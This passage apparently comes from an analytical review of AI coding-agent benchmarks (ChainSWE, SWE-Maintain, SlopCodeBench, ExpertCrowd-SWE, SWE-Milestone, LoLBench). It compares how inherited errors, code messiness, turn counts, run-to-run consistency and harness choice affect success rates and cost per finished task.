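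To count such cases, the researchers looked for second and third bugs that an agent fixed when starting from the developers' code but not when starting from its own. These made up 318 of 663 failures (48%) when the agent kept its full transcript for each bug. Some of the 318 are probably due to chance. SWE-Maintain also counted the reverse case, and found 346 tasks that agents completed only when starting from the developers' code and 66 that they completed only when starting from their own.

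Among failures the researchers could trace to a single shared file, undershooting was about nine times as common as overshooting. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agent to make "the minimal changes" needed to satisfy the bug report, which gave it little reason to restructure other files. The count also combines fixes that were plainly wrong with fixes that passed their tests but omitted something later work needed. Better testing would catch the first kind, but avoiding the second requires an agent that thinks beyond the current request.

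### When the agent's earlier code passes its tests

Pan and colleagues separated these possibilities by checking whether the agent's code from earlier requests passed all the tests for those requests. The table shows how often agents completed the new request with every earlier test still passing at the end. The last column gives the change in success on the new request alone.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | From developers' code | From own code | Change, new request only |
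|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later requests | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes, and the new request is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

Agents inherited failing tests in two thirds of the pairs, and this group accounts for nearly all of the damage. The developers' column shows that the other requests are easier, but each row compares the two starting points on the same requests. If an agent had already done part of the later work by accident, its own code would look better than it is. This happened in only ten cases, and the last row excludes them along with another 18 that the researchers couldn't check.

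Part of the 14-point loss comes from how SWE-Maintain counts success. If the inherited code already fails a test, the agent gets credit for the new request only if it also fixes that failure, which the request doesn't mention. The 5.6-point loss is therefore a better measure of how much old errors hinder new work, while the 14-point loss describes the condition of the code at the end. Agents also break correct code. Starting from the developers' code, they completed about 46% of the new requests, but only 33.6% with all earlier tests still passing.

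Only some of the inherited failures are subtle bugs. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding request. In another 26%, the tests failed on missing names or on functions that took the wrong inputs, though some of those tests may have required names that the developers happened to choose. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Agents' completion rate on new requests was still 4.4 percentage points lower in this last group, so the effect doesn't depend on missing names.

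The loss also grew along the chain, from 4.0 points at the second request to 7.2 at the third.

### Why the two losses differ in size

The two benchmarks' results are further apart than the headline figures suggest. ChainSWE's fall from 58.9% to 36.5% includes the first bug of each chain, where the agent has no earlier work to build on, while SWE-Maintain's figures exclude the first request. The table therefore compares only later tasks, using averages over the models or systems in each benchmark.

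| | Developers' code | Agent's own code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE, second and third bugs | 63.8% | 28.4% | 35.4 points |
| SWE-Maintain, new request and all earlier tests | 33.6% | 19.6% | 14.0 points |
| SWE-Maintain, new request only | 45.6% | 40.0% | 5.6 points |

The 14.0 points are the fairer comparison. ChainSWE counts a bug as fixed only if the pass-to-pass tests also succeed. The bugs in a chain share code, so those tests probably cover some of the earlier fixes.

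ChainSWE's selection of chains enlarges its loss. ChainSWE first ran another model, Qwen3.7-Max, from the developers' code and kept only chains in which that model fixed more than half of the bugs. This filter is reasonable because a bug that no agent can fix can't show the effect of inherited errors, but it also raises the baseline success rate, which leaves more successes to lose. SWE-Maintain's agents lost 42% of their successes when earlier tests also counted. The same proportional loss from ChainSWE's baseline of 63.8% would be about 27 points, so the higher baseline could account for more than half of the difference between SWE-Maintain's loss of 14.0 points and ChainSWE's loss of 35.4.

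Besides correct code, the ChainSWE baseline gives the agent the developers' tests for the earlier bugs and, according to the researchers, every earlier bug report with its fix. An agent could use this material to learn how the project works and what its developers expect. For the other modes, the researchers mention only the agent's own changes carrying over. Some of the measured drop in performance from building on bad code may therefore come from having less information.

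SWE-Maintain's small tasks, by contrast, tend to lower the measured loss. The developers' median change is 17 lines in one file, and 55 of the 200 later requests don't depend on the earlier ones. A mistake in one function is unlikely to disturb an unrelated 17-line change. If the loss on those 55 requests were zero, the average loss on the other 145 would be about 7.7 points, compared with 5.6 across all 200.

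ChainSWE's figures are also inconsistent. The main results show a loss of 22 points when the agent starts a new conversation for each bug, but an appendix that divides the results by source dataset shows losses of only 2 to 10 points, which average about 7.5 when weighted by the number of chains. A breakdown by the age of the bugs gives similarly small losses. If the appendix is right, the loss on second and third bugs is around 11 points, which is between SWE-Maintain's two figures. Every breakdown shows that agents do worse when they start from their own code, but ChainSWE is weak evidence for how much worse.

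ChainSWE's baseline runs the same bug from the developers' code, which separates the difficulty of a later task from the effect of the inherited code. Pan and colleagues say that sequential benchmarks such as ChainSWE can't do this, which is unfair to ChainSWE. SWE-Milestone, another benchmark of successive changes to a project, also compares continuous runs with independent ones. SWE-Maintain adds a distinction between inherited code that fails earlier tests and inherited code that passes them.

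ChainSWE's results for whole chains offer an indirect check on that division. If code that passes its tests were as good a starting point as the developers' code, agents would complete as many chains from their own code as from the developers'. They completed 17.0% from their own code and 20.0% from the developers', and the rate was lower from their own code in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context management. Code that passed its tests was therefore nearly as good a starting point. It may have been slightly worse, or the extra information in the baseline may explain the difference.

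### Agents' code does get messier

Untidy code could cause problems more gradually. Each change might pass its tests but make the next one a little harder, as when a programmer keeps adding special cases to one enormous function. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 36 problems, each with 3 to 8 stages, for a total of 196 stages. Agents start from an empty folder and extend their own program at every stage. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent has to choose how to organise it.

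One of their measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. They first give each function a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Each "if" or loop typically adds one. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

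Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 12 × √100 = 120. It also has six small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, which weigh 4 × √25 = 20 each. Erosion is the large function's share of the total weight, 120 out of 240, or 50%. If the agent builds the next feature by adding ten branches and 44 lines to the large function, that function's weight rises to 22 × √144 = 264, and erosion rises to 69%.

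Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 68% erosion, twice the figure for the human projects, and had more than twice the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It handled seven options with nearly identical pairs of branches, which a programmer would normally replace with one shared function.

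However, this decay hardly predicted failure. The correlation between erosion at one stage and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, where zero means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Erosion also correlated only weakly with the cost of the next stage, at 0.167. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost; longer programs take more reading even when they are tidy.

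Orlanski and colleagues also told three models to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code. For GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but so did the share of stages with every test passing, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The other two models did no better with the instruction than without it. There is no sign that tidier code helped within eight stages, though following the instruction may have distracted the models from the task, which could have hidden a benefit.

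Earlier errors mattered much more. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of new behaviour in 28.1% of stages, nearly twice the share in which it also passed the earlier tests.

### Code that passes its tests but behaves differently

A third paired experiment found that agents did worse when building on their own code than on developers' code, even when their own code passed its tests. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, started with 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar collections. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed all the existing tests and left the original issue unsolved. The same model then tried to solve the issue twice, once with its own version of the functions and once with the developers'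 version.

In 12 of 16 comparisons across four models and four collections, the success rate was lower when starting from the agent's code than from the developers' code, by up to 13.1 points. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts at a task succeeded, 64% of the successes started from the developers' code.

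This result conflicts with SWE-Maintain's less than it appears to. Pan and colleagues can rule out a loss of more than half a point only on the stricter measure, which requires all earlier tests to pass. On the new request alone, their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6, so the loss could be almost as large as the one Patel and colleagues found on bug fixes. Patel and colleagues also made sure that the second task involved the code the agent had written, whereas many of SWE-Maintain's later requests involve other parts of the project.

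Their experiment may slightly favour the developers' code. The issues describe faults in that code, so they are probably easier for an agent to follow there. Models have also memorised fixes from some of these public projects, as OpenAI's audit showed. SWE-Maintain also uses public projects but found no such advantage for the developers' code once earlier tests passed.

Patel and colleagues' agents were more likely to fail when their code checked inputs or handled errors differently from the developers' code. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the developers' function would stop with an error. When the agent's version had such a difference, the odds that only the developers' version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. The code's complexity and length at the first step didn't predict failure. A language model identified the differences and traced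 only about a fifth of the failures it examined to them, so most of the loss remains unexplained.

Tests can miss a mistaken change in error handling, and tidier code wouldn't necessarily prevent one. SWE-Maintain has a similar case in parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for automated jobs. The first request was to make it work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the request affected. Both versions passed the tests for that request and the next one. Code added later relied on the shared replacement, so at the third request, 8 of 10 tests failed for code built on the agent's version because `xrange` was undefined.

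Pan and colleagues' division into failing tests and harder-to-maintain code has no separate category for errors that no test covers, so code with such errors counts as passing. Their conclusion holds up better if the contrast is between incorrect code, whether or not a test reveals it, and code that is correct but untidy. Inherited errors clearly reduce success, and none of these experiments has found a comparable effect from untidiness. In SWE-Maintain, neither the size nor the complexity of the agent's earlier change predicted when it would hinder the next one, though there were only 36 such cases to study.

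Evidence from everyday projects is less direct. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from people working on the same projects, and followed merged changes for 90 days. On several measures, code quality and later maintenance differed more among agents than between agents and people. But agents and people may take on different work, so this comparison can't replace a paired experiment.

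Three short requests are also a poor test of a slow decline. If untidy code lowered agents' success rate by one percentage point with every change, the loss would be 20 points after twenty changes but only two points after two, which SWE-Maintain could easily miss. Results from SlopCodeBench's longer chains suggest that the decline isn't that steep, but those chains stop at eight stages, and the programs are new and fairly small. Pan and colleagues advise developers to protect later work by keeping earlier tests passing, not by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. Their results give good support for running the earlier tests after every change, but they don't justify giving up the review. In parse_crontab, the tests passed twice before the omission caused any trouble, and a reviewer who knew the project might have spotted it at the start.

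## ExpertCrowd-SWE: how many turns seven models take, and how consistent they are

We can apply the product rule to turns as well as stages. If every turn carries a small risk of ruining the task, an agent that takes more turns on the same task should fail more often. ExpertCrowd-SWE, which Vrdoljak and colleagues released in November 2026, allows a direct comparison because seven models attempted the same 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 turns and scored 67.3%, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 and scored 63.7%.

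### Criteria, blockers and gates

According to Toptal's *ExpertCrowd and HUD Collaborate to Advance AI Training and Evaluation* (2026), engineers from Toptal's freelance network wrote the tasks and graders, and the startup HUD ran them. Both companies sell data or tools for training AI models. The tasks are changes to 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

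Each grader has a list of weighted criteria, most of them checked by running the code. Some requirements are blockers, which limit the score if the agent misses them. Others are gates, which reduce it to zero. The score for a run is

r = g × min(w, c),

where w is the weighted share of criteria met, c is the cap set by a failed blocker (1 if none failed), and g is 0 if the run failed a gate and 1 otherwise.

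Suppose a ticket is to add credit notes to the invoicing program, and subtracting them from the customer's balance is a blocker that caps the score at 40% if the agent fails to do it. An agent that does everything else might meet 70% of the criteria by weight, but it scores 40%. If it also edits the project's existing tests to make them pass, and there is a gate against this, it scores zero. Because the headline scores include partial credit, five runs that score 100%, 100%, 90%, 40% and 0% give the model 66% for the task, although only two earned full credit.

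Blockers capped the score in 7.8% of the scored runs, and gates set it to zero in 2.3%. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a library for running background work, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero every time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

### Similar scores with a fifth of the turns

Each model attempted every task five times, with a limit of 1,000 turns per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task, which leaves 3,495 scored runs. The running time in the table includes grading.

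| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Median turns | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 160 | 80 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 33 | 36 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 127 | 56 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 166 | 40 min |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 137 | 100 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 160 | 51 min |
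| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 73 | 69 min |

The difference between the top two scores could be due to the choice of tasks, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points.

GPT-6 Astra would have to avoid a fatal error on 95.7% of its turns to earn full credit in 23.4% of 33-turn runs. At that rate, an agent that took 160 turns would earn full credit in fewer than one run in a thousand, but Claude Opus 5.5 earned it in more than a quarter of its runs.

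The product rule can still fit if Claude Opus 5.5's risk per turn is 0.8%, about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's 4.3%. But the same calculation gives 2.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both would then have about half of GPT-6 Astra's risk per turn, even though they earn full credit far less often. It is more likely that GPT-6 Astra does more work in each turn.

### How much work fits in a turn

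Suppose an agent has to read twelve files and has a 1% chance of misreading each one. It has an 89% chance of reading them all correctly, whether it opens one file per turn or three. If we applied the 1% risk to each turn instead of each file, an agent that opened three files per turn would seem to have a 96% chance, even though the work is the same.

Models differ in how many tool calls they make at once. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) recorded this for six models writing machine-checked proofs. When searching a library of existing mathematics, GPT-5.4 made three searches at once in 77% of its search turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made two at once in 82%. Gemini 3 Flash made more than one in only 8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never did. The pattern is similar on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where OpenAI's model takes the fewest turns and Google's takes the most,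 although the models in the proof study are older and were doing a different kind of work.

The running times also suggest that turns differ in size. Dividing each model's median time by its median number of turns gives about 65 seconds per turn for GPT-6 Astra, 30 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are only a rough guide to turn size because some models generate text faster than others.

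The tools may explain part of the difference. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave each model the type of tools its developer trains it to use. GPT-6 Astra had a command shell, where a single command can search several folders and then run the tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash had seven tools, including separate ones for reading a file, searching, and listing a folder.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* provides a check on this because it runs every model in the same minimal harness. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects. The table compares the average number of turns for the five models that appear in both benchmarks. The solve rate is the share of runs that pass all the tests of correct behaviour.

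| Model | Turns, ExpertCrowd-SWE | Turns, Senior SWE-Bench | Solve rate, Senior SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 | 76 | 61.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | 35 | 60.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 77 | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 80 | 125 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 162 | 254 | 44.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 took 4.6 times as many turns as GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only 2.2 times as many in the shared harness. Grok 4.6 took fewer than half as many turns as Claude Opus 5.5 on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but 64% more in the shared harness. The tasks differ, and some models had different reasoning settings, so the harness may not be the only cause of these changes. Still, the task doesn't fix the number of turns, so turns are a poor choice for n in the product rule.

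Among these five models, those that took more turns mostly solved fewer tasks, but this doesn't hold across the whole leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 averaged 141 turns and had the highest solve rate, 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 36 turns and solved 36.8% of tasks.

The choice of tools probably affects the number of turns more than the success rate. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, ran five models in four harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Accuracy was similar in all four, even when the only tool for doing the work was a command shell. They also note that many consecutive tool calls don't depend on each other's results and could share a turn.

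### Turns that search, check and repair

A failed search seldom wastes more than a little time, and searches for files took about 43% of the turns in the runs by Park and colleagues. That figure probably overstates the share for programming, because nearly half of those runs involved finding information in a large collection of documents.

Other turns, such as those spent checking work, reduce the risk of failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Among six agents it studied more closely, the strong ones spent 35% to 37% of their actions checking their work, and the weak ones 12% to 19%. Under the product rule, each check would count as another chance to fail. Checking isn't always necessary, though, since one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost none.

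Two runs of nearly the same length can involve very different work. One task was to change a single line of Django so that a formatting function would stop losing decimal places. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, and GPT-4 took 36 in the same harness. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks, and its fix worked. GPT-4 found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors while editing it repeatedly, never ran the project's tests, and failed the task.

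GPT-6 Astra may check its work as much as other models do despite its short runs, because a model that puts several commands in one turn can do a lot of testing in 33 turns. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the model as thorough in testing its code, sometimes more so than a small task requires, though this is the developer's own description.

### Do longer runs fail more often?

Comparing runs by the same model removes differences between models and tools. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the correlation between number of turns and score was between −0.15 and +0.17 for every model, so longer runs did about as well as shorter ones.

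A constant risk per turn should produce a clearer pattern. A quarter of Claude Opus 5.5's runs took 128 turns or fewer, and a quarter took 205 or more. If each turn carried a 0.8% risk of a fatal error, a 128-turn run would earn full credit about 35% of the time and a 205-turn run about 18%. The correlation between turns and full credit would then be roughly −0.3. The published correlations use partial scores, so this comparison is approximate.

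The published correlations also leave out some of the runs that matter most, because Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded runs that reached the limit on turns or output and ran those tasks again. They excluded 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and two by Grok 4.6. If all 27 Claude Opus 5.5 runs had lasted 1,000 turns and scored zero, including them would have brought the model's correlation to around −0.4. Runs that the output limit stopped early would have had less effect. The evidence that length doesn't matter therefore covers only runs that finished within the limits.

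The exclusions favour the same two models in the ranking. Counting the excluded runs as zeros would lower Claude Opus 5.5's score to about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to about 36%. This is the harshest way to count them, since an unfinished run can still earn partial credit. The main comparison would not change, because Claude Opus 5.5 would still match GPT-6 Astra's score while taking about five times as many turns.

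Differences in task difficulty can also make extra turns look like a cause of failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 agents took more turns in their failed runs than in their successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but agents take longer on harder tasks and also fail them more often. When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, those that succeeded took more turns, averaging 44.0, while those that failed averaged 39.6.

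The second comparison also has a weakness, because the agents that succeed on a hard task tend to be more capable and may work more thoroughly. Comparing repeated runs by one agent on one task would avoid both problems. ExpertCrowd-SWE has five such runs for nearly every model and task, but its published correlations pool each model's runs across all tasks.

### Five attempts at the same task

Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit five times in a row on nine of 100 tasks. An agent with an independent 26.6% chance of full credit on every attempt would do so on only 0.13% of tasks (0.266^5), so probably on none of the 100. The table compares the three best models' results with what they would achieve if every task were equally hard for them.

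| Model | At least once in five, predicted | At least once, actual | All five, predicted | All five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79 tasks | 47 | 0.13 tasks | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 tasks | 36 | 0.07 tasks | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 tasks | 25 | 0.0005 tasks | 1 |

The models succeed at least once on fewer tasks than predicted, and succeed every time on more tasks than predicted, because their successes are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-6 Astra's successes are the most concentrated. Fifteen tasks account for 64% of its full-credit runs, and it never earned full credit on 64 other tasks.

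Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 38 tasks, earning full credit on 46% of its attempts at them. Chance matters a good deal on tasks like these. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and that these early differences can lead to different approaches. The runs varied even when the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely continuation.

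On other benchmarks, too, models solve some tasks reliably and others inconsistently. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral 2 solved 49.1% of SWE-bench Verified in all five attempts, nearly five times the share expected if the attempts were independent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, chosen as a mid-range model, five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16.

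*SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents solved a third to a half as many tasks in all three attempts as in at least one, and it treats the drop as evidence of inconsistency. But the drop is small compared with what independent attempts would produce. An agent with a 40% chance on every task would solve 78% of them at least once in three attempts and 6% all three times, a twelvefold difference.

A measure of consistency needs to be read together with the success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

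(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and one that it solves half the time counts as 0. If success on ExpertCrowd-SWE means full credit, GPT-6 Astra's consistency is between 0.80 and 0.87 and Claude Opus 5.5's is between 0.64 and 0.76. Qwen 3.8 Max gets about 0.97, because it almost always fails.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Their overall measure of reliability also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures.

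A model's overall benchmark score can be stable even when its attempts at the same task vary widely. Of the seven models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most variation within a task, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. It also had the most stable overall score, with a margin of 0.4 points for variation between runs, because good and bad attempts at different tasks cancelled out.

ExpertCrowd-SWE was built from tasks selected for difficulty, which tends to exclude those that a leading model completes every time. Nine out of 100 is therefore a poor estimate of how much everyday work Claude Opus 5.5 can do reliably.

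Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Claude Opus 5.5 for users who can make several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. The first suggestion has good support, since taking the best of five runs raises Claude Opus 5.5's score to 80.9% and GPT-6 Astra's to 71.4%. But those figures rely on the benchmark's hidden grader to pick the best run, and agents' own tests were a poor substitute on *FeatureArc*.

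The second suggestion needs a condition, because GPT-6 Astra's consistency helps only if the user can tell beforehand which tasks it will complete. A user who knows that GPT-6 Astra handles a certain kind of change well can expect it to do so again, whereas one success by Claude Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence that the next attempt will work. For a single attempt at a random task from this set, Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly more likely than GPT-6 Astra to get full credit (26.6% compared with 23.4%).

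## What a finished task costs: TheAgentCompany, SWE-Milestone and LoLBench

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that Frank Xu and colleagues released in 2024 and updated in 2025, gave agents office tasks at a simulated software company. Its results table listed each model's success rate, number of steps and cost. The success rates became the best-known results and are the source of the claim that AI agents fail about 70% of office tasks.

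That claim describes older models, and a failure rate alone can't show whether an agent is worth using. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts on average to get one success, if the attempts are independent. At $1 an attempt, a finished task costs $3.33. In general,

cost per finished task = cost per attempt / success rate.

Two 2026 benchmarks, SWE-Milestone and LoLBench, publish both numbers for a range of models. The model with the cheapest attempts isn't always the cheapest per finished task. In the Claude Code harness, a LoLBench attempt cost $15.30 with Claude Opus 5 and $4.20 with MiniMax M3, but a finished task cost about $109 with Opus 5 and $140 with M3. On easier work, the cheap models also cost far less per finished task.

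### Twelve models on 98 milestones

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as a new feature. Reference solutions average 570 lines. An agent works through all of a project's milestones in one codebase, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on.

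The main score combines recall, the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes, with precision, which compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Suppose an agent fixes 12 of a milestone's 17 fail-to-pass tests, but one edit breaks 100 pass-to-pass tests. Its recall is 71%, its precision is 13/113, or 12%, and its score is 20%. Milestones average 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, so one bug can easily break 100 of them. To resolve a milestone, an agent has to pass every test of both types.

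The costs in the table are per project, and a project has 14 milestones on average. The last column divides that cost by the number of milestones resolved. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and the other models ran in their developers' own harnesses.

| Model | Score | Milestones resolved | Turns per project | Cost per project | Cost per resolved milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
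| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 13.4% | 676 | $114.96 | $61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 11.6% | 1,891 | $88.22 | $54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.9% | 6.3% | 999 | $71.10 | $81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.9% | 1,538 | $68.88 | $84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 11.0% | 1,208 | $62.97 | $41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 8.2% | 1,717 | $56.90 | $50 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 13.5% | 4.8% | 1,259 | $38.11 | $57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 5.5% | 770 | $27.02 | $35 |
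| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.9% | 9.6% | 1,109 | $25.01 | $19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 8.4% | 1,512 | $12.10 | $10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.2% | 8.5% | 800 | $4.32 | $4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17.6% | 1.3% | 1,846 | $3.57 | $20 |

Eight models cost more than GPT-5.3-Codex, and six of them scored lower. Gemini 3 Pro was the most expensive and scored about the same as Gemini 3 Flash, which cost roughly a ninth as much. But Gemini 3 Pro resolved the most milestones, so whether it was worth the extra money depends on whether unfinished work has any value.

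The figures in the last column are rough because they rest on few resolved milestones, about 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, about eight for Kimi K2.5 and one for MiniMax M2.5. A second success would have halved MiniMax's figure. The resolved milestones were also mostly early ones that depended on little else. Kimi K2.5 may be unable to do the later ones at any price, so its $4 figure doesn't mean that a company could buy a whole project's 14 milestones for $56.

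### The same milestones one at a time

Deng and colleagues also gave agents each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code. Scores rose above 80%, while the best continuous run, by Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands, scored 38.0%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in a continuous run.

Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can do the individual milestones and that accumulated errors cause the difficulty. The paired experiments in SWE-Maintain and ChainSWE found an effect in the same direction, but the size of the drop should be interpreted with some caution because these are partial scores. If an agent breaks an old test and never repairs it, that failure can lower the score of several later milestones, even if the new work on them is good.

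The continuous runs do worst on precision. Over a run, the number of working new features grows almost steadily, but agents break old tests faster than they repair them. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with a recall of 56% and a precision of 38%.

Working continuously can lower costs because the agent already knows the code. The saving peaked in the first half of a run, when the typical agent took about 17% fewer turns than it needed for the same milestone in isolation. The saving later disappeared as the agents had more errors to deal with. Near the end, some edited the same files over and over, while others gave up early. Accumulated errors can therefore raise the cost per finished milestone both by adding turns and by reducing the number of milestones finished.

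### Six models in five harnesses

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used much larger tasks. Its 100 tasks come from 29 software systems, including OpenJDK and Kubernetes. Each begins with an enhancement proposal, a document in which a project's developers describe what a change should do and its general design before anyone writes the code. A well-known example is the proposal to give Python a new parser, the component that reads a program's text and works out its structure.

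The proposals average 5,000 words, and the systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The developers' own solutions change about 5,500 lines on average, though the median is half that. Proposals rarely specify where in the code to make the change, and on average they include the names of only 7.3% of the classes involved.

Six models each made one attempt per task in up to five harnesses, with a six-hour limit and no internet access. Provider problems ruled out two of the 30 model-harness combinations. The table averages each model's results over its harnesses. A section of a proposal counts as completed when all its fail-to-pass tests succeed.

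| Model | Turns | Input tokens | Minutes | Cost per attempt | Sections completed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 182 | 31 million | 127 | $29.30 | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 10 million | 42 | $7.65 | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 193 | 34 million | 96 | $15.70 | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 207 | 24 million | 50 | $7.80 | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 | 56 million | 45 | $3.84 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
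| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 189 | 25 million | 55 | $0.72 | 3.8% | 0.4% |

As on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the number of turns predicts success poorly. MiniMax M3 took the most turns but resolved one task in a hundred. GPT-5.6 Sol's averages are low partly because 49 of its 100 runs in one harness produced no analysable result, mostly due to timeouts.

Agents read far more text than they write. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 took in 17.7 million tokens per task and generated about 150,000. That is roughly 107,000 input tokens per turn, nearly all of which the model had already received, because the harness resends the conversation each turn. If the conversation grows by the same amount each turn, doubling the number of turns almost quadruples the total input, until the harness starts to shorten the conversation. Developers charge less for repeated text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a million input tokens cost $8 when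 new and $0.40 when repeated, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Across all the agents, finding the relevant code took 60% of the turns before the first complete solution. Even so, the agents edited at most 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed, and missing some of the affected code was the most common cause of failure.

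### Separating the model from the harness

Peng and colleagues compared the effects of model and harness using the four models that ran in all five harnesses. The share of completed sections had a relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 62% between models in the same harness and 24% between harnesses with the same model. The four models don't include Claude Opus 5, which did best, so the choice of model probably matters even more than these figures suggest.

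Claude Opus 5 succeeded about equally often in three of its four harnesses, but it cost far more in two of those three than in the other.

| Claude Opus 5 in | Tasks resolved | Tokens generated | Minutes | Cost per attempt | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14% | 152,000 | 58 | $15.30 | $109 |
| OpenCode | 10% | 140,000 | 78 | $18.60 | $186 |
| Pi | 13% | 714,000 | 186 | $39.70 | $305 |
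| mini-SWE-agent | 14% | 752,000 | 186 | $43.60 | $311 |

The harness made less difference to the cost of most other models. GLM-5.2's most expensive harness cost only about one and a half times as much as its cheapest. In SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus 4.6 cost less in OpenHands than in Claude Code ($75.73 against $88.22 per project), but it also resolved about three fewer milestones. A team that wants to cut its bill should test several harnesses with the model it uses, because a result for one model may not apply to another.

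### Three models, two rankings

Within Claude Code, the order of three LoLBench models changes when failures count.

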